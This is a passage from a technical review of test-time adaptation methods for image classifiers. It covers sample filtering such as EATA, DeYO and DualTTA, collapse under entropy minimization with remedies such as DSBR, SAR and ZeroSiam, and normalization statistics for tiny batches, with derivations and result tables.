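This matters because the cosine depends on the number of classes. If the running average gives every class the same probability, a fully confident prediction has a cosine of 1/√C with it, and a less confident one has a higher cosine. The minimum is therefore 0.03 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but 0.32 for CIFAR-10's ten. A cutoff of 0.05 accepts confident predictions on ImageNet but rejects nearly everything on CIFAR-10, where a confident prediction would pass only if the running average gave its class a probability below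 about 0.016, compared with 0.1 if all classes were equally likely. EATA would learn from the first batch, when there is no average to compare with, and from almost nothing afterwards.

The study also set the penalty's weight to the ImageNet value of 2,000 instead of 1, which would keep γ and β close to their original values.

Another experiment in the study fits this explanation. A model adapted continuously to a stream of six corruptions in which Gaussian noise appeared twice, separated by 160 batches of other corruptions. Tent's accuracy on the noise rose from 74.37% the first time to 76.37% the second. BN adaptation and EATA each scored 72.46% both times, as one would expect if EATA had hardly changed γ and β. In Niu and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10-C, about 82% of the images passed the filters, and EATA did slightly better than Tent. The 2026 result is therefore weak evidence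 against filtering, but it does show that a setting from one dataset can easily leave EATA making almost no updates on another.

### When the background makes a prediction confident

Entropy measures only how confident a prediction is, so a low-entropy prediction may still depend on the background instead of the object. For example, if most trucks in the training images were on motorways, a network might confidently label a bus on a motorway as a truck.

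Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied this problem with Waterbirds, a benchmark of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. The background usually matches the bird during training, but often doesn't at test time. Among images of the bird and background combination on which the network did worst, the quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. A filter like EATA's would select those images.

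They explain this with a proposition about a linear classifier for two classes, labeled +1 and −1. Let v be the vector of an image's features, θ the weights and θ · v the logit. Lee and colleagues define a harmful sample as one that brings the average logits of the two classes closer together when the model adapts to it. Let ŷ be the predicted label and D the average feature vector of class +1 minus that of class −1, both on the test data. The sample is harmful if

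ŷ v · D < 0

An entropy step makes the prediction more confident, so it adds a positive multiple of ŷv to θ. The gap between the average logits is θ · D, so it changes by the same multiple of ŷv · D.

Suppose there are two features, shape and background, each positive when it suggests a waterbird, and the classifier gives both a weight of 3. At test time, waterbirds mostly appear on land, so D = (2, −1.2). Consider two images that the model labels "waterbird":

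- A clear waterbird on a nearly neutral background has v = (1, 0.2). The logit is 3.6 and v · D is 1.76, so adapting to this image widens the gap between the classes.
- An indistinct bird on open water has v = (0.2, 1). The logit is again 3.6, but v · D is −0.8, so this image is harmful.

Both predictions have an entropy of 0.12, so no entropy threshold can separate them. A deployed system can't check the condition itself either, because computing D requires the test labels.

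Lee and colleagues' method, DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), uses a substitute that needs no labels. DeYO cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and runs the network again. Shuffling destroys the object's shape but keeps local colors and textures. The score is how far the probability of the originally predicted class falls. If "truck" falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the score is 0.5, and the prediction probably depended on the truck's shape. If it falls only to 0.65, the score is 0.05, and the network may have recognized the road instead.

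DeYO adapts only to images with low entropy and a high score, and gives more weight to those with lower entropy and higher scores. Computing the score takes one extra forward pass. Lee and colleagues also tried shuffling single pixels and covering the center of the image, but shuffling patches worked best.

The table shows accuracy in percent. For the two benchmarks with misleading clues, it also shows accuracy on the worst group, such as landbirds on water. ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits whose color is a misleading clue to the class at test time.

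| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group | ImageNet-C, highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 83.2 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 20.1 | 18.0 |
| Tent | 83.0 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 9.8 | 43.1 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 52.4 | 60.8 | 18.0 | 47.8 |
| DeYO | 87.4 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 67.4 | 48.6 |

On Waterbirds, both Tent and EATA lowered worst-group accuracy by more than ten points, and EATA's filters didn't help. DeYO raised it by nine points. On ImageNet-C, where the corruptions leave each object in its usual surroundings, DeYO's advantage over EATA shrank to 0.8 points.

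DeYO's test assumes that an object's shape identifies it. In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that some predictions rightly depend on texture or fine detail. A leopard's spots, for example, remain visible after shuffling, so a correct prediction of "leopard" may get a low score.

Shamsi, Becirovic and colleagues (2024), in *ETAGE*, raise a different objection, that an unstable prediction can get a high score whether or not the change to the image destroyed the object's shape. They reason that for a small change, the fall in probability is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient with respect to the image. Shuffling patches is not a small change, so this approximation supports the argument only loosely.

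Their remedy is to skip images with large gradients as well. They tested it on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, using 11 corruptions at the highest severity. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 91.1%, compared with 87.4% for DeYO, but on CIFAR-100-C the difference was only half a point. EATA scored 1.5% on CIFAR-100-C, barely above chance, possibly because of its settings in that test rather than its design.

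*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) considers it infeasible to filter images directly by gradient size. Its method, SAR, instead uses an entropy threshold to remove some of the images with large gradients. Shamsi and colleagues combined DeYO's test with an entropy threshold in their 2026 work on adapting several copies of the normalization parameters.

### What the filters throw away

Press and colleagues found that Tent kept about 85% of its gain when it adapted only to images it had initially misclassified, which seems to conflict with filtering. But they tested only Gaussian noise of medium severity, and at that severity EATA's filters lower Tent's error only modestly, from 45.3% to 42.6%. At the highest severity, the same filters lower Tent's error by 6.6 points, probably because severe noise leaves many more predictions close to guesses, giving the filters more to remove. Press and colleagues'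 result still suggests that a filter discards many images that could have helped.

Sample selection may keep many images that the network has misclassified. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-C, EATA adapted to 11.7% of the images and had classified about 60% of those correctly. DeYO adapted to 13.7% and had classified about two thirds of those correctly. EATA used about half of the images in its original tests, so these shares depend heavily on the network and the settings.

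Some methods try to recover some of the samples that the filters discard. *POEM* (Yi, Deng and colleagues) checks each batch again after the update, and the model learns in a second update from images whose entropy has fallen below the threshold. With 1,000 classes the threshold is 2.76, so an image whose entropy falls from 2.9 to 2.6 is now included. Predictions for images recovered this way were more accurate than for other images in the same entropy range.

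Checking again adds updates, which could help on their own, so Yi and colleagues also gave the older methods the same number of updates. Adding the recovered images still raised average accuracy on four ImageNet-C corruptions slightly for all three methods, from 33.3% to 34.8% for Tent, from 40.7% to 41.3% for EATA and from 41.4% to 42.1% for DeYO. *SPARNet* (2025) instead learns from the high-entropy images with a self-supervised loss, which does not rely on their predicted classes.

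Nguyen and colleagues' method, DualTTA, also learns from images that it judges the model has got wrong. It makes two altered versions of each image. In one, it shuffles the patches, as DeYO does. In the other, it randomly changes the mean and spread of the channels in an intermediate layer, which alters the style of the image but should leave the object recognizable. It then measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls in each version:

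- If the probability falls by more than 0.4 after shuffling and by less than 0.7 after the change of style, the prediction is likely correct, and DualTTA minimizes its entropy.
- If the probability falls by less than 0.4 after shuffling and by more than 0.7 after the change of style, the prediction is likely incorrect, and DualTTA maximizes its entropy.

DualTTA learns only from images whose predictions it judges likely correct or likely incorrect. It judges a prediction likely incorrect only if the probability falls by more than 0.7, so the probability must have started above 0.7. These are therefore always confident predictions, which Tent would leave alone or reinforce. On 50,000 images with impulse noise, 71% of the predictions that DualTTA judged likely correct were right, and 82% of those it judged likely incorrect were wrong.

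The table gives a vision transformer's average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, as measured in the two papers.

| Method | *POEM* | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 39.7 | 39.8 |
| Tent | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| EATA | 63.0 | 62.4 |
| DeYO | 62.4 | 58.6 |
| The paper's own method | 66.2 | 63.0 |

In both papers, EATA's simpler filters beat DeYO on this network, and using any of these filters gives most of the gain over Tent. DualTTA is only 0.6 points more accurate than EATA. On a ResNet-50 with group normalization, DualTTA was less accurate, at 41.8% compared with EATA's 45.4%.

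Maximizing entropy accounts for only part of DualTTA's results. Without it, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.7% on ColoredMNIST and by about half a percentage point on PACS and Office-Home.

Nguyen and colleagues also added the maximizing step to EATA, which raised its accuracy on Office-Home from 52.3% to 55.7%, still below the source model's 59.1%. That version treated a confident prediction as likely incorrect if it was too similar to the running average of past predictions. But such similarity indicates redundancy rather than error. In a car driving behind a truck, the classifier would become less confident about the truck because it had already predicted "truck" so many times. The gain may therefore come from spreading the predictions over more classes, as SHOT's diversity term does, and not from unlearning mistakes.

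## Collapse to a single class and sharpness-aware minimization

Filtering changes which images Tent learns from, but Tent still minimizes entropy. Entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, whether a classifier identifies every image correctly with certainty or answers "truck" with certainty for every image, so the loss does not favor the correct classifier. An adapted model has collapsed when it predicts one class, or a few, for almost every input. On a balanced test set with 1,000 classes, a model that always predicts the same class is right 0.1% of the time.

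*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) calls collapse to a single class a trivial solution because the model can reach it without using the image. The affine parameters alone can produce it. In a standard vision transformer, the last normalization layer comes just before the classifier. If that layer's γ is 0, it outputs β for every image, and a suitable β makes the classifier predict one class with full confidence. Gradient descent can't leave this state because the entropy gradient there is zero.

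### A lower bound on the dominant class

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove a short bound that connects low entropy to collapse. Suppose that every image in a batch has the same top class k. Let p_ik be the probability of k for image i, H_i the entropy of that prediction and H̄ the mean entropy of the batch. Then

mean of p_ik ≥ exp(−H̄)

The proof takes three steps:

1. No class has a higher probability than k for image i, so −ln p_ic ≥ −ln p_ik for every class c.
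2. The entropy H_i is the average of −ln p_ic over the classes, weighted by p_ic. It is therefore at least −ln p_ik, which means that p_ik ≥ exp(−H_i).
3. Averaging over the batch gives mean p_ik ≥ mean exp(−H_i). Because exp(−x) is a convex function, its mean is at least exp(−H̄), by Jensen's inequality.

With a mean entropy of 0.80, class k must have an average probability of at least 45%. At 0.1 the minimum is 90%, and at 0.01 it is 99%.

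The bound depends on all the images having the same top class. If their top classes differ, the entropy can be just as low while the predictions are varied and correct. Kang and Guo study vision-language models, in which corruption makes the features of different images more alike. They prove that sufficiently similar features give every image the same top class. They argue that entropy minimization then preserves this agreement, because its gradient raises each image's top logit the most. But the argument applies only to steps on the logits, not to Tent's updates to shared parameters, so it doesn't prove that a real network will keep giving every image the same top class.

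### Prediction bias

Collapse can occur even when the model's initial predictions for a batch do not all agree. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* attributes collapse to prediction bias, a skew in how often the model predicts each class. Distribution shift moves the features, but the classifier's decision boundaries stay fixed. If the features of tumor images cross a boundary and mix with those of normal tissue, the model classifies too many tumor images as normal before adaptation begins. Entropy minimization then tightens the mixed group as if it were one cluster and draws in more of the uncertain images, so the next update starts from a stronger skew.

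The table shows four cases for a ResNet-50 with group normalization. In the first two, the network learned to find tumors in tissue images from one hospital and then adapted to images from another. In the last two, the network was trained on ImageNet.

| Shift | Class | True share | Share of predictions before Tent | Share of predictions after Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
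| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Severe fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 5, the source model must already have missed at least 70% of the tumor images, and after adaptation it missed all of them. At hospital 4, the initial skew was milder, and adaptation reduced it. With moderate noise, the adapted model's most frequently predicted class still made up only 0.3% of its predictions. In severe fog, a quarter of the predictions were "geyser" from the start, perhaps because fog looks like a geyser's steam.

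These cases don't separate the effect of the skew from that of low accuracy. The shares imply that the source model misclassified at least 35% of the images from hospital 5 but may have misclassified as few as 13% of those from hospital 4. A model that makes more errors gives Tent more wrong predictions to reinforce, whether or not they favor one class.

### Weighting by inverse class frequency

The remedy proposed in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, called DSBR, multiplies each image's entropy by a weight:

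weight = 1 / (K × P̂)

K is the number of classes, and P̂ is the share of recent predictions that went to the class predicted for this image. If 85% of the predictions are "normal" and 15% are "tumor", the weights are 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. Each group then has half of the total weight. This stops the larger group from dominating the gradient, but doesn't force the model to predict the two classes equally often.

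A batch of 64 images is too small to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 classes well, so DSBR keeps a running average, P̂. It starts at 1/K for every class, and each batch updates it to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the class's share of the new predictions.

On the hospital images, balanced accuracy over 20 pairs of hospitals averaged 87.4% for the source model, 87.9% for Tent and 96.5% for DSBR. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on each class, so a model that always answers "normal" scores 50%. Although Tent's average was slightly higher than the source model's, its accuracy fell to about 50% on a substantial share of the pairs, while DSBR did not collapse on any of them.

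The area under the ROC curve supports the idea that the main fault was a misplaced boundary. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen tumor image gets a higher tumor score than a randomly chosen normal one. It was already 97.0% for the source model, and DSBR raised it by only 1.8 points while raising balanced accuracy by 9.1 points. The source model evidently ranked the images well but classified too many of them as normal.

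Across four medical datasets, DSBR raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points with a convolutional network and 2.6 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for Tent. DSBR slightly lowered the transformer's accuracy on the smallest dataset, which consists of brain scans. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, DSBR raised the accuracy of the group-normalized ResNet-50 from 31.4% to 48.8% and that of a vision transformer from 39.8% to 64.4%. Tent reached 32.2% and 51.9%.

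DSBR did less well when images arrived sorted by class, because correct predictions then favor one class for long stretches. The transformer scored 42.2% with DSBR on such a stream, below Tent's 53.0%. Increasing the averaging coefficient from 0.9 to 0.99, which averages over a longer period, raised DSBR's score to 56.2%.

### Three hard conditions and the choice of normalization layer

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, approached collapse through the network and the optimizer. They identified three conditions that are common in use but absent from the standard benchmarks:

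- The stream mixes several kinds of shift. Their test shuffles all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions together.
- Batches are small, in the extreme case a single image.
- The mix of classes changes over time. Their test has one stage for each of the 1,000 classes, and that class is more common during its stage. In the hardest version, each stage contains only one class.

In each condition, batch normalization computes misleading statistics because the batch mixes different shifts, contains too few images or covers only a few classes. Group and layer normalization avoid this problem, so Niu and colleagues compared all three types. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity and includes their method, SAR.

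| Network | Method | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time | Classes in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | Source model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| | Tent | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | Source model | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| | Tent | 13.4 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| | EATA | 38.1 | 36.5 | 31.6 |
| | SAR | 38.3 | 34.5 | 37.2 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalization | Source model | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
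| | Tent | 16.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| | EATA | 55.7 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| | SAR | 57.1 | 56.3 | 58.0 |

In the earlier EATA experiments, Tent raised a batch-normalized ResNet-50 to 42.6% accuracy on standard streams at this severity, a large gain. Under each of the three conditions, it fails almost completely. With group normalization, Tent fails less severely but still does worse than no adaptation. Even on an ordinary stream with evenly mixed classes and severe Gaussian noise, Tent harmed the group-normalized network, though it improved the batch-normalized one.

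The compared networks also differ in more than the type of layer. The transformer has a different architecture, and the two ResNets had different accuracies before adaptation. A test with another method gives more direct evidence for the role of batch statistics. Test-time training with a rotation task worked on the batch-normalized network even with single images. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the method making 20 altered copies of each image, which together form a batch.

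### Large gradients before collapse

To find out why networks without batch normalization still collapse, Niu and colleagues recorded the size of the gradient while Tent adapted the group-normalized ResNet-50 to Gaussian noise. At medium severity, the gradient's size stayed stable. At the highest severity, it rose suddenly as the predictions began to concentrate on one class, then fell almost to zero. They concluded that some images produce large, misleading gradients that make the model collapse.

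*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* argues that large gradients result from collapse rather than cause it. It measures each image's gradient on the source model, then adapts the model in separate runs on images from different percentiles of gradient size. The outcome was nearly the same in every run. Leaving out the images with the largest gradients did not prevent collapse, and including them did no harm where adaptation worked. This is good evidence against the idea that certain images are harmful from the start, but an image's gradient could still become large and harmful later, as the model changes.

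Niu and colleagues tried to limit large updates by clipping the gradient, using the vision transformer with shot noise and images in class order. Limiting each component to 0.001, or the length of the whole gradient to 0.1, prevented collapse but hardly improved on the source model. The model collapsed when the component limit was 0.005 or the length limit was 1.0. They judged that no limit would suit all cases, because the scale of the gradients varies across networks and distribution shifts. They also object that clipping can change the gradient's direction, but this happens only when each component is clipped separately.

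### The sharpness-aware step

SAR stands for sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization. It looks for parameters at which the entropy is low and stays low when the parameters change slightly, so that one bad update does little damage. If E(θ) is the entropy with parameters θ, SAR minimizes the worst value within a distance ρ:

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of E(θ + ε) ]

Solving the inner problem exactly would be expensive, so SAR approximates it, following an existing training method called sharpness-aware minimization:

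1. Let g be the gradient of E at θ. For small ε, E(θ + ε) ≈ E(θ) + ε · g.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ε · g is at most ρ‖g‖. It reaches this value when ε points along the gradient and has length ρ, so the worst perturbation is ε̂ = ρg / ‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at θ + ε̂, return to θ and step downhill with the new gradient:

θ ← θ − η ∇E(θ + ε̂)

The derivation ignores how ε̂ changes with θ; including this would add second derivatives. SAR uses ρ = 0.05. If θ has two components and g = (3, 4), the length of g is 5 and ε̂ = (0.03, 0.04). The step then uses the gradient at θ + (0.03, 0.04), which is uphill from θ.

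Substituting ε̂ into the first line gives a worst entropy of approximately E(θ) + ρ‖g‖, so SAR minimizes the entropy plus a multiple of the gradient's length. This favors parameters at which gradients are small, whereas clipping shortens a large gradient after it appears.

One of SAR's two added safeguards is to skip images above EATA's entropy threshold, which removes some of the images with large gradients. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* instead credits the filter with helping merged clusters separate by removing wrongly assigned images near the boundary.

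SAR also keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the original affine parameters if this average falls below a small threshold, since a collapsed model's predictions have almost no entropy. On the four medical datasets, SAR left the vision transformer's accuracy unchanged to one decimal place and changed the convolutional network's accuracy on only one dataset. A possible reason is that entropy can't exceed 0.69 with two classes, so a threshold suited to 1,000 classes may keep resetting a model that hasn't collapsed. The study did not test this explanation.

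The filter keeps SAR's running time close to Tent's when it removes many images. On severe Gaussian noise, SAR used only 12,710 of 50,000 images to update the group-normalized network, and it took 115 seconds to Tent's 110. In a later measurement with a vision transformer on different hardware, SAR took 382 seconds and Tent took 193.

SAR's gain over Tent also depends on how badly Tent fails, which varies between studies. On mixed corruptions, Tent lowered the group-normalized network's accuracy to 13.4% in the original experiments. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, the same type of network reached 32.1% with Tent, slightly above the source model. That paper attributes its higher baselines to how the software packages were installed.

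### SAR2 and feature regularization

*Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR by monitoring the features that the network passes to its classifier. It defines two measures. Redundancy is the sum of the squared correlations between different feature dimensions, divided by the number of dimensions minus one. Inequity depends on the prediction p′ that the classifier makes for the average feature vector of a batch:

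inequity = ln C − H(p′)

If no class dominates, the average lies between the classes, so p′ is close to uniform and inequity is close to zero. If the classifier assigns even the average to one class with certainty, inequity reaches its maximum, ln C.

Severe noise raised both inequity and redundancy before adaptation began. In a run that ended in collapse, inequity grew faster and faster from early on, while redundancy was stable at first and jumped when the model collapsed.

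SAR2 adds both measures to SAR's loss as penalties. If they were computed directly on a batch whose images all belong to one class, reducing redundancy could push the features of similar images apart. SAR2 therefore computes them from one average feature vector per predicted class and keeps these averages in memory for classes missing from the current batch.

One experiment in the paper also tests the claim that the initial skew matters. The two penalties were applied to a few random batches before Tent was run on severe Gaussian noise with classes in order. With the Tent stage unchanged, accuracy on the group-normalized ResNet-50 rose from 2.6% without this preparation to 5.1% after two steps, 16.3% after four and 33.5% after six. The preparation may also have improved the model in other ways, but this intervention is better evidence that the starting state matters than a comparison of different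 shifts.

Inequity resembles the diversity term in SHOT, which encourages a model to predict all classes equally often on average. With 1,000 classes and a batch of 64, confident predictions cover at most 64 classes, so the diversity term can make the average uniform only by making individual predictions less confident. Inequity averages the features before classifying them, so individual predictions can stay confident. On standard streams, Tent scored 25.1% with the group-normalized ResNet-50, 38.2% with the diversity term added and 48.9% with inequity added.

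### ZeroSiam

Another approach is to change the network's structure so that the predictions used for learning differ from those used as a reference. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) borrows this asymmetry from self-supervised learning, where it stops a network from giving every image the same representation.

ZeroSiam inserts one linear layer, the predictor, between the features and the classifier. Each image then has two predictions. The target prediction p_r comes from the original features, as before. The online prediction p_o comes from features that have passed through the predictor. The loss is

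L = H(p_o) + KL(p_o ‖ p_r) + KL(p_r ‖ p_o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which measures how much two distributions differ. The method treats p_r as a constant when computing gradients and updates the predictor together with the affine parameters. The system's output is still p_r.

Suppose the target prediction is 0.7 for truck and 0.3 for bus. If the online prediction is the same, the loss is just its entropy, 0.61. Raising "truck" to 0.9 in the online prediction cuts the entropy to 0.33 but adds a divergence of 0.27, so the loss falls only to 0.60. Raising it to 0.95 increases the loss to 0.72. The online prediction therefore can't become much more confident than the target without increasing the loss. But updating the affine parameters also makes the target more confident, so the entropy can still fall over many steps.

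This doesn't remove the trivial solution from the loss. If both predictions are "truck" with certainty for every image, the entropy and both divergences are zero. Any protection must come from the path the updates take. Chen and colleagues state a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the updates settle at a point where the entropy remains above a positive minimum. They also argue that the predictor absorbs shortcuts, such as favoring one class, because it is simple and learns them quickly. In their measurements, the predictor, which starts as the identity, moved further from it when the classes in the stream were more unevenly ordered.

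Asymmetry seems to help even without such learning. On a vision transformer with classes in order, Tent scored 47.3%. Adding a fixed predictor, set to the identity plus small random numbers, raised the score to 60.7%, and a learned predictor raised it to 64.1%.

The next table compares the newer methods with SAR on the same streams as before. The four ZeroSiam values for single images and ordered classes combine its reported averages for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions.

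| Network | Method | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time | Classes in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group normalization | SAR | 38.3 | 34.5 | 37.2 |
| | SAR2 | 43.3 | 53.8 | 51.7 |
| | ZeroSiam | 40.4 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Vision transformer | SAR | 57.1 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| | SAR2 | 61.2 | 67.4 | 64.6 |
| | ZeroSiam | 57.1 | 63.9 | 64.1 |

SAR2 is the most accurate throughout, but it takes about twice as long as Tent, while ZeroSiam takes about as long as Tent. SAR2 was also run with learning rates four to five times SAR's, so the penalties may not account for all of its advantage over SAR.

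Chen and colleagues also adapted five networks, one image at a time, using only images that each network had initially misclassified, and then measured accuracy on all the images. The source models averaged 29.0%, Tent 21.7%, SAR 33.8% and ZeroSiam 52.0%. Tent had kept most of its gain in a similar test by Press and colleagues with medium noise, but Chen and colleagues used the highest severity and included several small networks. Adapting on wrong predictions can apparently help a network in easier conditions but still make Tent collapse in harder ones.

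### What flatness contributes

SAR combines a filter, a sharpness-aware step and a reset, so its results don't show which of them prevents collapse. In theory, seeking flatness may not be enough on its own. A fully collapsed model has zero entropy and a zero gradient, and small changes to its parameters leave both near zero, so it also nearly minimizes the sharpness-aware objective. Seeking flatness can still make the model less likely to reach collapse.

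The experiments below add one component at a time. The columns for classes in order come from Niu and colleagues, and the other two columns come from *Adapt in the Wild*.

| Components | ResNet-50, classes in order | Transformer, classes in order | Transformer, mixed corruptions | Transformer, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | 24.6 | 47.6 | 16.5 | 47.7 |
| With filter | 31.7 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
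| With filter and sharpness-aware step | 37.0 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 55.7 |
| With filter, sharpness-aware step and reset | 37.0 | 58.2 | 57.1 | 56.3 |

For the transformer, the sharpness-aware step adds between 1.4 and 5.2 points. The filter adds far more on mixed corruptions, and the reset adds more when classes arrive in order. For the ResNet, the sharpness-aware step adds 5.3 points and the reset adds nothing.

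Those 5.3 points come almost entirely from five corruptions. Accuracy rose from 2.4% to 49.3% on fog, from 3.1% to 18.7% on glass blur and from 14.5% to 24.5% on zoom blur, with smaller gains on frost and snow. It changed by less than one point on the other ten. The sharpness-aware step thus mainly helped runs that were failing, but it did not recover all of them. On snow and frost, the transformer stayed at about 20% until the reset raised it to almost 50%. The reset fired only three times in all of SAR's experiments and never in SAR2's.

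No run in these comparisons used the sharpness-aware step without the filter, so the filter may be necessary for it to work. Niu and colleagues plotted the entropy around the adapted parameters and found a wider low-entropy region for SAR than for Tent. But SAR also uses the filter and Tent doesn't, so the plot doesn't show that the sharpness-aware step produced the wider region, or that the wider region prevented collapse.

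Methods without the sharpness-aware step can do better than SAR. On standard streams with the group-normalized ResNet-50, Tent with only the inequity penalty added reached 48.9% accuracy, while SAR reached about 35% and 37% in two other papers. DSBR and ZeroSiam also omit the step, and both beat SAR on that network in all three hard conditions.

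## Adapting with tiny batches or a single input

A moving car may have to classify each image as it arrives instead of waiting for a batch of 64. Small batches cause two separate problems. First, the normalization statistics become noisy, which harms any method that recomputes them, even without gradient steps. Second, the entropy loss is computed over too few inputs for them to constrain one another, which can happen with any type of normalization layer.

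The two problems can appear at different batch sizes. In *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2023) adapted a ResNet-50 to the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in turn, at the highest severity. Without adaptation, its error was 82.0%. With batches of 64, BN adaptation without source statistics lowered the error to 68.6%, and Tent lowered it to 62.6%. With batches of 16, the error was 70.8% for BN adaptation but 92.0% for Tent. The statistics were still usable at that size, so Tent's failure probably came from the entropy updates. Smaller batches also mean more updates for the same number of images, which can speed up a collapse unless the user lowers the learning rate. With single images, BN adaptation also failed, and its error reached 99.2%.

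### Why one image gives poor statistics

The mean of m independent values from a channel with standard deviation σ has a standard error of σ/√m. A layer with 56 × 56 positions gets 3,136 values per channel from one image. If these were independent, the standard error would be only 0.018σ.

But positions in the same image are related. A channel that responds to metal may be active across most of a picture of a truck and almost nowhere in a picture of a dog. If the average correlation between two positions is ρ, the squared standard error is

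σ² [1/m + (1 − 1/m)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, the standard error is 0.32σ, about the same as for ten independent values. Adding positions hardly reduces it, because the term with ρ does not shrink, but using 64 unrelated images lowers it to 0.04σ. Group and layer normalization avoid the problem because they use one image's statistics during training as well as at test time.

### Running averages of past images

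The blend that Schneider and colleagues proposed in 2020 limits this noise by giving the source statistics a fixed pseudo-sample size. Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues (2021), in *MixNorm*, also use earlier test images. Their method works as follows in each batch-normalization layer:

1. Start with a running mean and variance equal to the source statistics.
2. For each new image, move both 0.1% of the way towards that image's own statistics.
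3. Make one altered copy of the image by random cropping and flipping, and compute the mean and variance over the image and its copy together.
4. Normalize with a mixture of 95% running statistics and 5% statistics from step 3.

The network predicts from the original image only. Suppose a channel has a source mean of 0, and every foggy image gives it a mean of 2. The mixed mean is 0.10 for the first image and 1.30 after 1,000 images. Most of that correction comes from earlier images, although Hu and colleagues describe the method as estimating accurate statistics from a single sample.

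They report that the error stays stable at batch sizes from 1 to 200, while Tent's rises as batches shrink. They chose the settings using severe Gaussian noise, which is also one of the test corruptions. A variant for larger batches replaces the 0.1% rate with 0.9 × 10^(−3/B), where B is the batch size. The rate is 0.0009 for one image, 0.38 for eight and 0.81 for 64, so with large batches the method behaves much like ordinary BN adaptation.

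### Class diversity

Su and colleagues trace the error in small batches to reduced class diversity. A batch of two images can contain at most two classes, so its statistics describe those classes as well as the fog. They calculate that a batch from CIFAR-10 contains 9.57 classes on average with 200 images and 1.82 with two. Their formula treats every possible combination of class counts as equally likely, which is not the case for independently drawn images. For K equally common classes and N independent images, the expected number of classes is

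K [1 − (1 − 1/K)^N]

This gives almost exactly 10 classes for 200 images, 3.4 for four and 1.9 for two. With the correction, small batches still miss most classes.

For independent images, low class diversity in a batch is part of the sampling noise, since channel means vary between images partly because of class. It becomes a separate problem when images arrive sorted by class, because even a large batch then covers few classes.

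Like MixNorm, the method keeps a running average:

new average = m × batch statistics + (1 − m) × old average

Su and colleagues choose m from 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 by weighing class diversity against the number of past images included. They count a batch as included until its weight falls below a tenth of the newest batch's weight, which covers 21 batches when m = 0.1 and 229 when m = 0.01. On CIFAR-10, their rule selects m = 0.1 for batches of four (84 images) and m = 0.01 for single images (229 images).

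The method then mixes in source statistics, giving them up to half of the weight. Layers in which source and target differ more get a larger source share, for stability. If α is the source share, the variance is

ασ_s² + (1 − α)σ_t² + α(1 − α)(μ_s − μ_t)²

The last term, which the 2020 blend lacks, accounts for the distance between the two means. With a source mean of 0 and variance of 1, a target mean of 2 and variance of 4, and α = 0.5, the blended variance is 3.5 with this term and 2.5 without it.

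The table gives the percentage of ImageNet-C images misclassified in the same experiment as above.

| Batch size | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| BN adaptation, no source statistics | 68.6 | 70.8 | 83.1 | 92.7 | 99.2 |
| Blend with a pseudo-sample size | 64.1 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Running average alone | 66.2 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
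| Running average mixed with source | 64.2 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 66.0 | 68.8 |

The full method is about as good as the older blend on ImageNet-C and much better on CIFAR-10-C, where its error with single images was 21.1%, compared with 37.5% for the blend and 43.5% for the source model. The running average adds images as well as classes, so these results don't show that diversity matters more than the number of images.

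Using past images also has drawbacks. When Su and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10-C corruptions together, the error with single images rose from 21.1% to 37.3%, probably because the average no longer described any one corruption. They also found that results can be poor at the start of a stream, before the average has settled.

### Setting the source share from the current batch

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *DomainAdaptor*, avoid a running history. Their AdaMixBN layer sets the source share by comparing distances between statistics:

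α = 1 − average over images of d_st / (d_t + d_s)

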